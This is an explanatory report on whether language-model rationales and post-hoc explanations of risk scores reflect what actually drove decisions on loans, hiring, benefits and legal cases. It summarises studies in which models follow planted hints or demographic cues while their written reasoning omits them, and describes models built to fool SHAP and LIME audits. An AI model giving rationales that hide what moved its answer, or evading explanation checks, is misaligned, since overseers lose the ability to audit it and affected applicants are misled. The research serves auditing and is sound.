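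The wording is broad enough to affect the study of AI. The best protection against false positives is to compare each judge's recent judgments with those the same judge wrote before 2022, but that comparison is hard to describe as anything other than an analysis of a named judge's professional practice. A researcher in France can still estimate the share of AI text for a whole court without using any names, but that figure will hide the difference between judges if one signs whatever the software drafts and the others never use it.

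## Does a language model's rationale match what moved its answer?

Published text seldom shows what a model contributed to a decision, but anyone who can run the model can run counterfactual tests on it, as the auditor did with Mira's file. Many language models also produce text that looks like their reasoning, either a chain of thought written step by step before the answer or a short explanation after it. Both are model rationales, and researchers have spent several years comparing them with the factors that change the output.

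### What a rationale can get wrong

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rationale can be unfaithful to the factors that moved the answer. An incomplete rationale leaves out a factor that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites a factor that had no influence. The line printed beside Mira's score was incomplete because it left out her addresses, and close to unsound because the income gap it cited had barely moved the score.

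Luo and colleagues illustrate incompleteness with an experiment that Matton and colleagues published in 2025. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. One was a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Across 100 runs, the model preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model preferred the older applicant, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. In its explanations, the model attributed its choice to the applicants' traits and skills in more than 80 per cent of runs, and never to gender.

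In one run, the model preferred the younger applicant for her problem-solving. In a run with the genders swapped, it preferred the older applicant for her experience. Either explanation would satisfy a reader, because both are respectable grounds for choosing a nurse. The omission of gender becomes visible only when someone compares the two versions.

An auditor can detect an unsound rationale fairly easily by changing what it cites and seeing whether the answer stays the same. Detecting an incomplete one is harder, because it requires changing things the rationale does not cite, and a permit file may contain hundreds of those.

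### Planted hints

Early researchers avoided this problem by choosing the hidden factor in advance. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues found that models' answers sometimes followed social stereotypes that their chains of thought did not mention. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. These models often followed a hint in the prompt without acknowledging it.

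Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on two newer but small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. To each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, they added a remark in favour of one option, picked at random. When a model switched to the favoured option, they checked whether its rationale mentioned the remark. After they adjusted for answers that had changed by chance, the rationale mentioned the remark in 22.5 per cent of these cases for Qwen and 12 per cent for Gemma.

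They also told the models to ignore any opinion in the question and decide on the evidence. Some answers still moved to the favoured option, and the rationales for those answers now mentioned the remark in only 2 per cent of cases for Qwen and in none for Gemma. The instruction did improve results on a second measure, which compares each factor's influence with how often the rationale credits it. It may have weakened the remark's influence while making the remaining influence harder to detect.

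Quiz questions are very different from legal work, but an official who writes "I am minded to refuse" at the top of a prompt gives the model much the same kind of hint. From these results, she has little reason to expect the draft to acknowledge it.

### Searching for factors that nobody planted

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden factors without choosing them beforehand. They had seven models make three kinds of yes-or-no decision: whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 synthetic applications) or admit a student (1,500 synthetic applications). The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. All date from 2025, and several of their developers have since released successors.

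To start the search, the researchers sorted the files for each task into ten groups of similar files and took three from each. Another language model read these 30 files and listed features that might sway a biased evaluator, such as gender, religion or the tone of the writing. It did not see any answers from the models under test.

For each proposed factor, another model wrote two versions of a file, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. It might change a man's name to a woman's, for example, and leave the rest of the résumé the same. The researchers discarded 42 per cent of the proposed factors because the two versions also differed in some other way. For the loan task, 152 factors remained.

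The researchers next dropped any factor that the model cited as a ground for its decision in more than 30 per cent of its ordinary answers. They applied the same limit to the pairs in which the model approved one version and rejected the other. Only these flipped pairs provide evidence that a factor influenced the decision, so a faithful rationale should mention the factor there.

Finally, a statistical test shows whether answers flip more often in one direction than the other. This is needed because models sometimes change their answers after trivial edits, so a few flips prove very little.

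### One sentence about religion

In the loan task, the researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation without changing the finances. Across 2,500 files, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

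The test behind this result, McNemar's test, ignores every file on which the two versions got the same decision. Call the number of files that the model approved only in the minority-religion version *b*, and the number that it approved only in the majority-religion version *c*. If religion made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The statistic measures how far the split departs from that:

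(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose *b* is 226 and *c* is 133, an invented split that fits the published result. The difference is 93 files, which is 3.7 per cent of 2,500, and the total is 359. The statistic is 93² / 359, or about 24. A fair coin would produce a split this uneven about once in a million attempts.

That margin matters because the researchers tested many factors. At the usual 5 per cent level, 100 factors with no effect would produce about five false alarms. The researchers therefore divided 5 per cent by the number of factors tested, which raised the threshold for the statistic from about 4 to as much as 13, still well below the religion result.

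Some other results in the study are stronger than they appear. It reports 52 hidden effects, but the published confidence intervals for 17 of them include zero, which seems to contradict the claim that they are significant. The researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two separate groups, which ignores the fact that each file was compared with its own twin. For religion, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points. An interval that accounts for the pairing would run from about 2.2 to 5.2 points on the invented split.

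The 133 flips in the other direction limit what the result can show about any one applicant. If they are noise, about as many of the 226 are probably noise too, and only the surplus of 93 is due to religion. Someone among the 226 who lost the loan in the majority-religion version would then have roughly a four in ten chance of belonging to that surplus, and her file would not show whether she did.

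### Which effects stayed hidden

In the models other than Grok, which had only three hidden effects, all 22 hidden gender effects favoured women and all 21 hidden effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. These totals overstate the number of separate findings, because the researchers often tested gender in several ways, for instance through first names and pronouns. The 22 gender results come from 12 combinations of model and task, and the other 21 from 10. The agreement in direction is still striking, and Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases. They have no direct evidence of this and warn that other features of the files could have affected the direction.

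The totals also exclude every effect that the models mentioned, and some of those were far larger. The table lists a few of them alongside effects the models did not mention.

| Feature that helped the applicant | Task | Effect on approvals (points) | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good English | Hiring | 21.5 | 79% |
| Living near the job | Hiring | 20.0 | 100% |
| Willingness to learn | Hiring | 18.0 | 100% |
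| International experience | Hiring | 11.5 | 100% |
| Minority ethnicity | Loans (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal tone | Loans (Gemma 3 27B) | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Minority religion | Loans (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Error-free English | Loans (Gemma 3 12B) | 3.5 | 1.0% |

The hidden effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points. A reader of the hiring rationales would therefore have learned about several of the strongest influences and missed some weaker ones. This is better than the nurse experiment might suggest, although a weak influence from religion can matter more to a court than a strong one from another factor. English appears in both halves of the table. The models discussed it openly when screening job applicants but hardly ever when assessing loans, so an auditor cannot assume that a model that reports a factor in one kind of case will report it in another.

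When testing Claude Sonnet 4 on loan decisions, the researchers removed 127 of the 152 candidate factors because the model cited them too often. They removed most of these before finishing the statistical analysis, so it is unknown how many had any effect.

The 30 per cent limit is also crude. If the model cites a factor in 30 per cent of flipped cases, applicants in the other 70 per cent get an incomplete rationale. The check even counts a denial as a mention. For example, Grok often wrote that an applicant's background was irrelevant to the loan. If the background had changed the decision, that rationale would be worse than one that never mentioned the background, yet the method would have classed it as open.

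One pair of files from the loan task shows that an incomplete rationale can be convincing. A 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564 wants a large loan for a motorcycle. When the file described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, suspected fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Both remarks about the income are reasonable, so an official who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the model had written the opposite about an otherwise identical file. The example also shows a weakness of invented data, because loan officers will rarely see an applicant like this.

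The researchers checked the method by instructing one model to secretly favour certain applicants. The search found 34 of the 40 secret preferences. But it can only find factors that someone or something has proposed, and Mira's four addresses might not have been among them.

### Tests on legal authorities

None of those three tasks is a legal decision. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a counterfactual test on legal material. They tested for the other defect, a rationale that cites something that did not affect the answer. In law, the cited item would typically be a statute or precedent.

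The researchers used seven models that anyone can download, including one tuned for legal reasoning, and required each to name the authority it relied on. In one task, the model read the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and decided whether the state had violated a particular article of the Convention. The researchers then kept the facts the same and asked about a different article. For example, prison staff reading a detainee's medical letters without his consent looks like a violation of Article 8, on private life, but not of Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the article it names should therefore change its verdict when asked about Article 3 instead of Article 8.

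Across all tasks, the models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 per cent of their answers. Their verdicts followed it much less reliably. With Articles 8 and 3, changing the article changed the verdict in 31 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, because a state may have violated both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues also used cases in which the correct answers differ, and report that the gap remains. Noise is a more serious problem. Rewording the question, with the same article and facts, changed 14 to 23 per cent of verdicts, so some of the changes that seem to show attention to the law are probably accidental. Each comparison used about 30 cases, so the estimates are imprecise. For the model with the lowest figure, 31 per cent, the plausible range is 14 to 48 per cent.

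In another task, the models had to pick the correct summary of a precedent from five options. The researchers replaced the name of the precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. The models changed their choice in at most 22 per cent of cases, and some never did. This is weaker evidence against the models, since a competent lawyer could also work out the answer from the surrounding text.

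The researchers also tried to read each model's leaning from its internal state at the end of every sentence. They found no case in which the model had settled on a verdict before it first named the authority. This offers little reassurance, because the models usually named the authority by repeating the question in their opening sentence.

For someone checking a draft judgment, a correct citation is therefore weak evidence that the cited law shaped the result. Verifying that a case exists would have caught *Cousins* in Mississippi, but it does not show whether a cited case affected the outcome.

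### Benefit rules and the second ground for refusal

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a language model's own decisions on benefits. Immigration decisions have also had little attention, and *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) described bias in models that make them as under-explored. The closest work on benefits concerns models that explain refusals issued by a separate rule-based program.

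*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family's assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it owns a suitable home. Under the rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. A model given the rules and the application explained that the assets were too high, which was true. But if the family spends down its savings and reapplies, the program will refuse it again because of the home.

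A test that changes one feature at a time would find no operative factor here. Arunkumar instead asks whether any change to the features an explanation cites could reverse the decision. When several grounds each justify the refusal, the explanation passes only if it cites at least one feature from every ground. A feature that two grounds share counts for both. The housing explanation fails because it cites a feature from only one of the two grounds.

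Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models, for three sets of benefit rules and four sets of rules for computer systems. When a refusal had several grounds, the best commercial models' explanations passed 92 to 99 per cent of the time, while the weakest model's passed 23 per cent of the time. Even models that reasoned at length often failed when there were four or more independent grounds. Asking for every applicable rule instead of a short explanation helped all the downloadable models that had room to improve.

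The question an auditor asks also matters. When Arunkumar asked another language model whether the reasons were correct, it approved nearly every explanation, including those that wouldn't have helped the applicant. When a strong model was asked whether acting on the explanation would work, it did spot the failures. An agency could ask the people who review its letters this second question.

These results come from a program whose rules are known exactly, so they can be compared with the correct answer. When the language model makes the decision itself, there is no known list of grounds to check its explanation against.

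### Explaining a decision that someone else has made

An official may also make the decision herself and use the model only to write the reasons. The model then has no decision of its own to explain, but its text can still vary with the person the decision is about. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) told five models the decision in each of 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law, and asked them to justify it. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic group, usually signalled by a name in the prompt.

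The main result is that the explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level. This is less informative than it seems, because Veldanda measured the size of each difference but ignored its direction. Two names from the same group would also produce texts of slightly different lengths, so the average difference measured this way is always above zero.

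Differences that show which group received the fuller explanation are more useful, but there are fewer of them. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims contained about one and a half fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, but this rests on only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities were about two words shorter than those for white people, which is well within chance. Of 25 such comparisons, four were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about one. The evidence that models give some groups less thorough explanations is therefore suggestive at best. An authority that sends thousands of letters could check them for such differences by running the same file through the model under several names.

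A label on the file can also change a rationale. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked models to judge which of two summaries was better and showed them labels for the kind of software that had written each. The researchers then swapped the labels, or attached a meaningless official-looking badge, without changing the summaries. They report that both the verdicts and the explanations shifted substantially towards the labels. Similarly, if a triage system marks Mira's file as suspicious, a model that later drafts her letter may find grounds in the file to match that label.

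Tapwal and colleagues had more success when they made the model write notes on each summary, with quotations, and then score the summaries from those notes alone. An agency could follow the same order for its own drafts and fix the notes on the evidence before the model sees any score or proposes an outcome.

### When chains of thought are worth reading

The evidence so far mostly concerns decisions that a model could make without writing anything down. A model can answer yes or no to a one-page loan application directly, so its chain of thought may contribute little to the answer. But according to Arcuschin and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that on sufficiently complex tasks the model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, which makes the chain of thought more useful for monitoring.

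A model probably needs written steps to calculate a pension from 30 years of contributions at changing rates. If it does, an auditor who finds a wrong rate in the chain of thought has probably found the cause of a wrong total. When the model decides whether Mira's income is "stable", however, it may form a leaning from the whole file and write the steps to fit. Many administrative decisions combine a calculation with a judgement, and their chains of thought may be informative about the calculation but misleading about the judgement. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even a necessary chain of thought can leave things out.

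Training a model to reason at length does not clearly solve this. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged planted cues 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for ordinary models. But when Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one built on the same base, each had three hidden effects on the loan task. The reasoning model showed no similar advantage there, though three effects are too few to establish that the two models are equally faithful.

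Another way to judge a rationale is by whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. Researchers usually test this by showing a predictor, often a second language model, one answer with its explanation and asking how the first model will answer an altered question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that rationales do help, but it also reports a serious failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and cited her occupation. When the researchers changed her from white and never married to Black and divorced but kept her occupation the same, the prediction reversed, so a reader who trusted the explanation would have guessed wrong.

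The size of the benefit depends on whether one counts the questions the predictor declined to answer. In one set of results from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), reading the explanations raised the predictor's overall accuracy from 45 to 59 per cent. But the predictor could decline to guess, and the explanations led it to guess on 76 per cent of questions instead of 61. Its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 73 to 77 per cent. An official who reads rationales might likewise become much more willing to predict what the system will do, but only slightly better at it.

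### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that altering the input is a sound way to test a language model's explanations. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change a prediction. Models can also answer from what they learned in training, regardless of what the file contains. An edited file may read unnaturally, and the model may respond to the odd wording instead of the changed fact.

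Their first two points are a serious problem for anyone who infers a hidden factor from changing one file once. They matter less in a test on thousands of pairs, because random flips go in both directions and largely cancel out. The auditor who found that Mira's addresses mattered ran each version only once, so she would need to repeat the runs and reword the file in harmless ways before relying on the result. The point about unnatural edits is harder to answer, because repetition does not help if every edited file has the same odd feature. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that some of their pairs probably still had such flaws.

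A deeper objection is that all these tests compare one output with another. They can show that a model's rationale is inconsistent with its answers to altered files, but they do not reveal the computation that produced either. On this view, the tests measure self-consistency, and a model could pass by being consistently wrong about itself. This matters a good deal to researchers who want to know what happens inside a model, but less to an auditor, who wants to know whether a different religion or address would have led to a different answer. Comparing outputs can answer that question. A pass does not show that the rationale is complete, however, because it may still omit a factor that the auditor never varied.

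### Making the answer fit the rationale

If a rationale omits something that influenced the answer, one remedy is to remove that influence. Luo and colleagues let the model answer once, use a second model to delete from the file everything the rationale did not credit, and submit the rest as a new case. In the nurse example, this would remove the applicants' genders. On the questions with planted hints, the correlation between a factor's influence and how often the rationale credited it rose from about 0.3 to about 0.9 for both models.

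The method suits cases in which the omitted facts should not count. But a legal file also contains facts that the decision-maker must consider, and the first rationale may have missed one. If the model's first rationale for Mira mentions only her income gap, the procedure deletes her permanent contract from the file before the model answers again. The new rationale might well be faithful, but the decision would be worse, and a court that asked whether anyone had considered the contract would find that the software had removed it.

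## Can an explanation of a risk score be relied on?

Unlike a language model, which can write an explanation of its answer, faithful or not, a risk-scoring model produces only a number. If an official sees a list of factors next to the score, a second program has usually produced it afterwards by analysing how the model behaves. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation. It looks like a measurement because it is calculated, but these programs use several different calculations, which answer different questions.

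### One score, several explanations

To score a file, a system first reduces it to a list of features, such as age, income and number of addresses. In the simplest systems, each feature adds a fixed number of points, so anyone can see how much each one contributed. Models that learn from past cases often let the effect of one feature depend on the others, which leaves no single obvious way to divide the score among the features.

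A hypothetical system scores applicants only on whether they have had many addresses (A) and whether a payslip is missing from their file (B). It recommends refusal at 50 points or more. Tomas has both factors and scores 60.

| Many addresses (A) | Missing payslip (B) | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 30 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 20 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 60 | Refuse |

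Having many addresses adds 20 points on its own, and a missing payslip adds 10. Together they add 50, so 20 of Tomas's points arise only because he has both.

**Counterfactual explanations** describe what would have had to be different for the result to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) as a way to help people understand, contest and alter automated decisions. A program searches for a slightly changed version of the person's file that gets the other outcome. There are two for Tomas, who would have scored 30 with the payslip or 20 with fewer addresses. Either score means approval, so the payslip and the number of addresses are both operative factors.

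**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the best-known software for the calculation is SHAP. The method starts with neither factor, adds them one at a time and notes how far the score rises at each step. If A comes first, the score goes from 10 to 30, a rise of 20. If A comes second, it goes from 20 to 60, a rise of 40. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

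A: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30

B: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20

The two values add up to 50, the difference between Tomas's score and the 10 points he would have had with neither factor. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has over a million combinations to score, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample.

**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, makes many altered copies of the file, scores them and fits a simple additive formula to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more, and someone has to choose how much more. If all four versions of Tomas's file count equally, the formula gives A 30 points and B 20, the same as the Shapley values. If each removed factor halves a copy's weight, it gives about 33 and 23. If the version with neither factor counts for almost nothing, it gives 40 and 30. These add up to 70 points, more than the whole score, because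 each figure includes the 20 points that arise only when A and B are both present.

All of these explanations are true to the model. What Tomas does next depends on which one the office sends him.

| What the office tells Tomas | What he is likely to contest |
|---|---|
| With the missing payslip, we would have approved you | The facts: he did send it, or can send it now |
| With fewer addresses, we would have approved you | The law: the statute is about income, not addresses |
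| Addresses 30 points, payslip 20 points | The weight of the addresses, as the larger factor |

If he is told only about the payslip, he can probably get his permit, but he will never learn that the system counts addresses, and it will keep counting them for everyone else. The list of points would show him this, but he may then spend months arguing about addresses when one document would have been enough.

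He also can't rely on the points to work out what would change the result. Suppose refusal started at 35 instead of 50. Sending the payslip would lower his score from 60 to 30 and get him the permit. But subtracting the payslip's 20 points from 60 leaves 40, which wrongly suggests that he would still be refused.

### Compared with whom?

The Shapley calculation compared Tomas with a baseline applicant who had neither factor. A different baseline gives different values. Tomas scores 40 points more than someone who has few addresses but is also missing a payslip, and the calculation attributes all 40 to his addresses because the two applicants do not differ on the payslip. He scores 30 points more than someone who has many addresses and complete papers, and the calculation attributes all 30 to the missing payslip.

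SHAP usually averages over a group of people. If everyone in the group has few addresses and four-fifths are missing a payslip, SHAP assigns 38 points to Tomas's addresses and 4 to his missing payslip. A defect that most applicants share almost disappears from the explanation, even though correcting it would have got Tomas his permit.

A Shapley value explanation of a risk score compares the applicant with a baseline, and no choice of baseline is neutral. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that choosing an appropriate baseline is difficult, and that one common choice sets every feature to zero. For a permit application that records age and income, this would mean comparing the applicant with someone aged zero who has no income.

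*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives an example in which the choice of explanation method could decide a discrimination claim. A removal company's model recommends every man and no woman, and ignores whether the applicant can lift. In the company's data, 90 per cent of applicants are men. For a male applicant who lifts well, SHAP as first defined by its inventors gives his sex 0.05 points and his lifting 0.05, as if the model had used both equally. Lifting gets credit because every good lifter in the data is a man, so lifting well reveals the applicant's sex. A version called KernelSHAP treats the two features as unrelated and gives sex 0.10 and lifting nothing. A third method, which treats all combinations of features as equally common, gives sex 0.50.

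The last two methods agree that only sex counted, but one gives it five times as much importance as the other. When 90 per cent of the baseline applicants are men, the average recommendation is already 0.9 out of 1, so being a man can add only 0.1. The reported effect of being a man shrinks as the share of men among the applicants rises, even though the rule excludes every woman.

Shapley values are trusted partly because of a mathematical proof that they are the only way to divide a total that meets four reasonable conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never contributes. The proof applies only once someone has defined the game, including what it means for a feature to be absent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that there are many ways to define absence and that they give very different results, which in their view makes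 the uniqueness claim meaningless. An authority that cites the proof to defend an explanation still has to justify how it represented absent features.

### How much the methods disagree

The differences between explanation methods are large on real data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. The correlation is 1 when two methods rank the features in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

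The paper responds that many of these methods compute different quantities, so they should not be expected to agree. Disagreement is informative only when two methods use the same baseline and alter the file in the same way. That is fair, and Tomas's case supports it, since 40 and 30 do not contradict 30 and 20. This helps a specialist who can look up the settings, but a person who gets a letter listing three factors cannot know which quantity the office computed.

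How the data is prepared can affect an explanation as much as the method used to produce it. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that sorting ages into bands before running SHAP could make age look much less important in a decision, although the model had not changed. Banding is common and would not look suspicious in a code review. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared raw and banded features under a fixed model. Banding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8 per cent of cases, but in some conditions the SHAP values changed greatly for up to 94 per cent of cases while the class stayed the same. Somewhat reassuringly, the instability was mostly in the size of the values, not in which feature came first. LIME's results varied from one run to the next, and with five or more bands,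 banding changed them no more than rerunning LIME did.

Explanations can also differ between models that reach the same decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found this by varying the model while keeping the explanation method fixed. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues report that two kinds of model agreed on 94 per cent of predictions on a diabetes dataset, yet their SHAP explanations could differ for a patient about whom they agreed. On a breast-cancer dataset, the explanations for a classifier that was 96 per cent accurate looked much like those for the same classifier trained on random labels, so a sensible-looking list of factors is poor evidence that a model has learned anything.

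### When the authority picks the explanation

Whoever runs the system normally chooses how its scores are explained. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, such as a developer looking for faults in her own model, from adversarial ones, in which the person giving the explanation would rather nobody used it to challenge the decision. In an adversarial context, the provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the baseline data, and can defend each choice as reasonable. An immigration office can be in both positions. It has a strong reason to want accurate explanations when it tests a new system, but a much weaker one when Tomas appeals its decision.

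Counterfactual explanations give providers the most obvious opportunity to cherry-pick because there are so many to choose from. On a standard credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked whether an auditor could catch a provider who left out explanations that made it look bad. They count an explanation as cherry-picked if another one ranks higher under the provider's own rule for choosing.

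One of their invented examples shows how a lender could get round that definition. A lender's model rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary contract. It would have accepted a man of the same age who earned €28,000, or a 31-year-old woman who earned €26,000 and had a permanent contract. If the lender's rule is to change as few features as possible, it must disclose the first alternative, which changes only gender and income, and so reveal that gender matters. If the rule is to stay as close as possible to the real applicant, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it discloses the second, because its distance is 1.025 and the first's is 1.044. Both rules are defensible, so a lender that picks its rule after seeing the alternatives can hide the role of gender and still pass a check against the rule it announced.

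Hinns and colleagues then simulated a provider who claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, but who avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. They gave the auditor the full code. She found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but checking the first 100 would have revealed eight explanations that broke the stated rule. A random sample of ten of those 100 cases would miss all eight about four times in ten.

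Her task was harder without the random settings the provider had used. The researchers ran the search with many different settings, and in 25 of 100 comparisons, runs that avoided the sensitive features did better on the stated rule than runs that did not. They conclude that setting the procedure in advance is more promising than looking for manipulation afterwards.

A provider can also build the model to deceive the explanation program. SHAP and LIME test a model on altered files, many of which don't resemble any real person's. A model that recognises such files can treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments by Slack and colleagues in which such models deceived both programs, including on data about reoffending. Researchers have made some progress in detecting this deception.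 *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and reports that its proposed test, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones.

These demonstrations used public datasets and are not evidence that any authority has done this. They show that an honest explanation and a selected one can look the same to the person who receives it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that even a basic check that an explanation matches the model requires permission to run the model, and that an examiner with that permission can ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, using cases she chooses.

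### Passages that lawyers could not use

Court files consist mostly of text, where the equivalent of a list of factors is a set of highlighted passages. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested whether such passages make sense to a lawyer. They trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, using 1,573 cases with a violation and the same number without. Its predictions were reasonable but far from perfect, with an F1 score of 0.77 (F1 is a common measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1).

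Two programs then picked out the passages behind the predictions. MaRC looks for short stretches of text that preserve the prediction when everything else is blanked out, and weaken it when they are blanked out themselves. ISR ranks the words by several methods, including LIME, and for each case keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most.

One legal expert marked by hand the facts that supported the outcome in ten cases where the Court had found a violation. A second expert then read the passages selected by MaRC, ISR and the first expert, 30 sets in all, without seeing the rest of the case. The second expert judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or pieces of dates and paragraph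 numbers. The first expert's selections contained less text in total than MaRC's but were far more often sufficient.

The sample is so small that seven failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 per cent, and one person gave all the verdicts. The study reports agreement between experts of 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But these figures come from a training round on five other cases, in which the experts rated passages one at a time, a task the researchers later dropped, so they do not show that another lawyer would have agreed with the second expert.

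It is also unclear what went wrong. The model may have relied on clues that no lawyer would accept, in which case the useless passages accurately show what it used. Or the programs may have cut the text in the wrong places, and several of the expert's complaints were about key words missing just before or after a passage. On an automatic test of how well the passages alone preserve the model's confidence, MaRC scored 0.61, ISR 0.28 and randomly chosen words 0.25. ISR's passages may therefore be a poor guide to what the model used, although ISR did better on a second measure. MaRC's seven failures are more worrying, because its passages did appear to account for much of the prediction.

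An authority could make its letters look better by switching to a program that highlights whole, readable paragraphs. Lawyers would probably approve of the letters more often, but the letters would not show any more accurately how the system reached its score.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black box models is the wrong approach for such decisions. She reasons that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and even one that predicts the scores well may use different features from the model.

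Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to its scores and claimed that the system depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The formula could reproduce many of the scores without showing how COMPAS had computed them.

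Rudin would rather use models that a person can read in full. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, yet according to Rudin a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well. Having fewer inputs also reduces the chance of a data-entry error. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 2 per cent of forms with two. People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. They may therefore assume that the score already covers it.

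Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, at least for data that comes as a table of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. She accepts that some fields might need a model nobody can read, but says she has not come across such a field. Bordt and colleagues also favour readable models where the public is unwilling to give the operator any discretion, though they warn that this may impede innovation.

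Rudin's evidence is strong for criminal records but weaker for a file like Mira's, which contains contracts and letters. A three-rule model can't use those documents until they are turned into features. If a language model does this, people will be able to read the rules but may not be able to tell how the language model derived the inputs.

A readable model can also leave the choice of features unexplained. Bordt and colleagues describe a medical model that includes patients' ages but not whether they smoke. Its explanations can point only to age, even if smoking caused the disease, and a patient who read its rules would not discover the gap without thinking to ask about smoking.

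Tomas's system is about as readable as a model can be. If the office had sent him the table with the four scores, he would have seen both ways to get his permit and the extra 20 points for the combination, without Shapley values or LIME. He still would not know why the office counts addresses or why refusal starts at 50. He would have to ask the people who built or bought the system, and they may be able to tell him only that officials used to refuse people with many addresses more often than others.

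## Does human review make the reasons the human's own?

When people object that nobody can explain a score, authorities often reply that the score does not determine the decision, because an official reviews every file and signs every decision. If the official really reviews the file, the reasons in the decision letter are her own, whatever the software printed. Whether officials really review the files is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested it on judges.

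### Why the law wants a human

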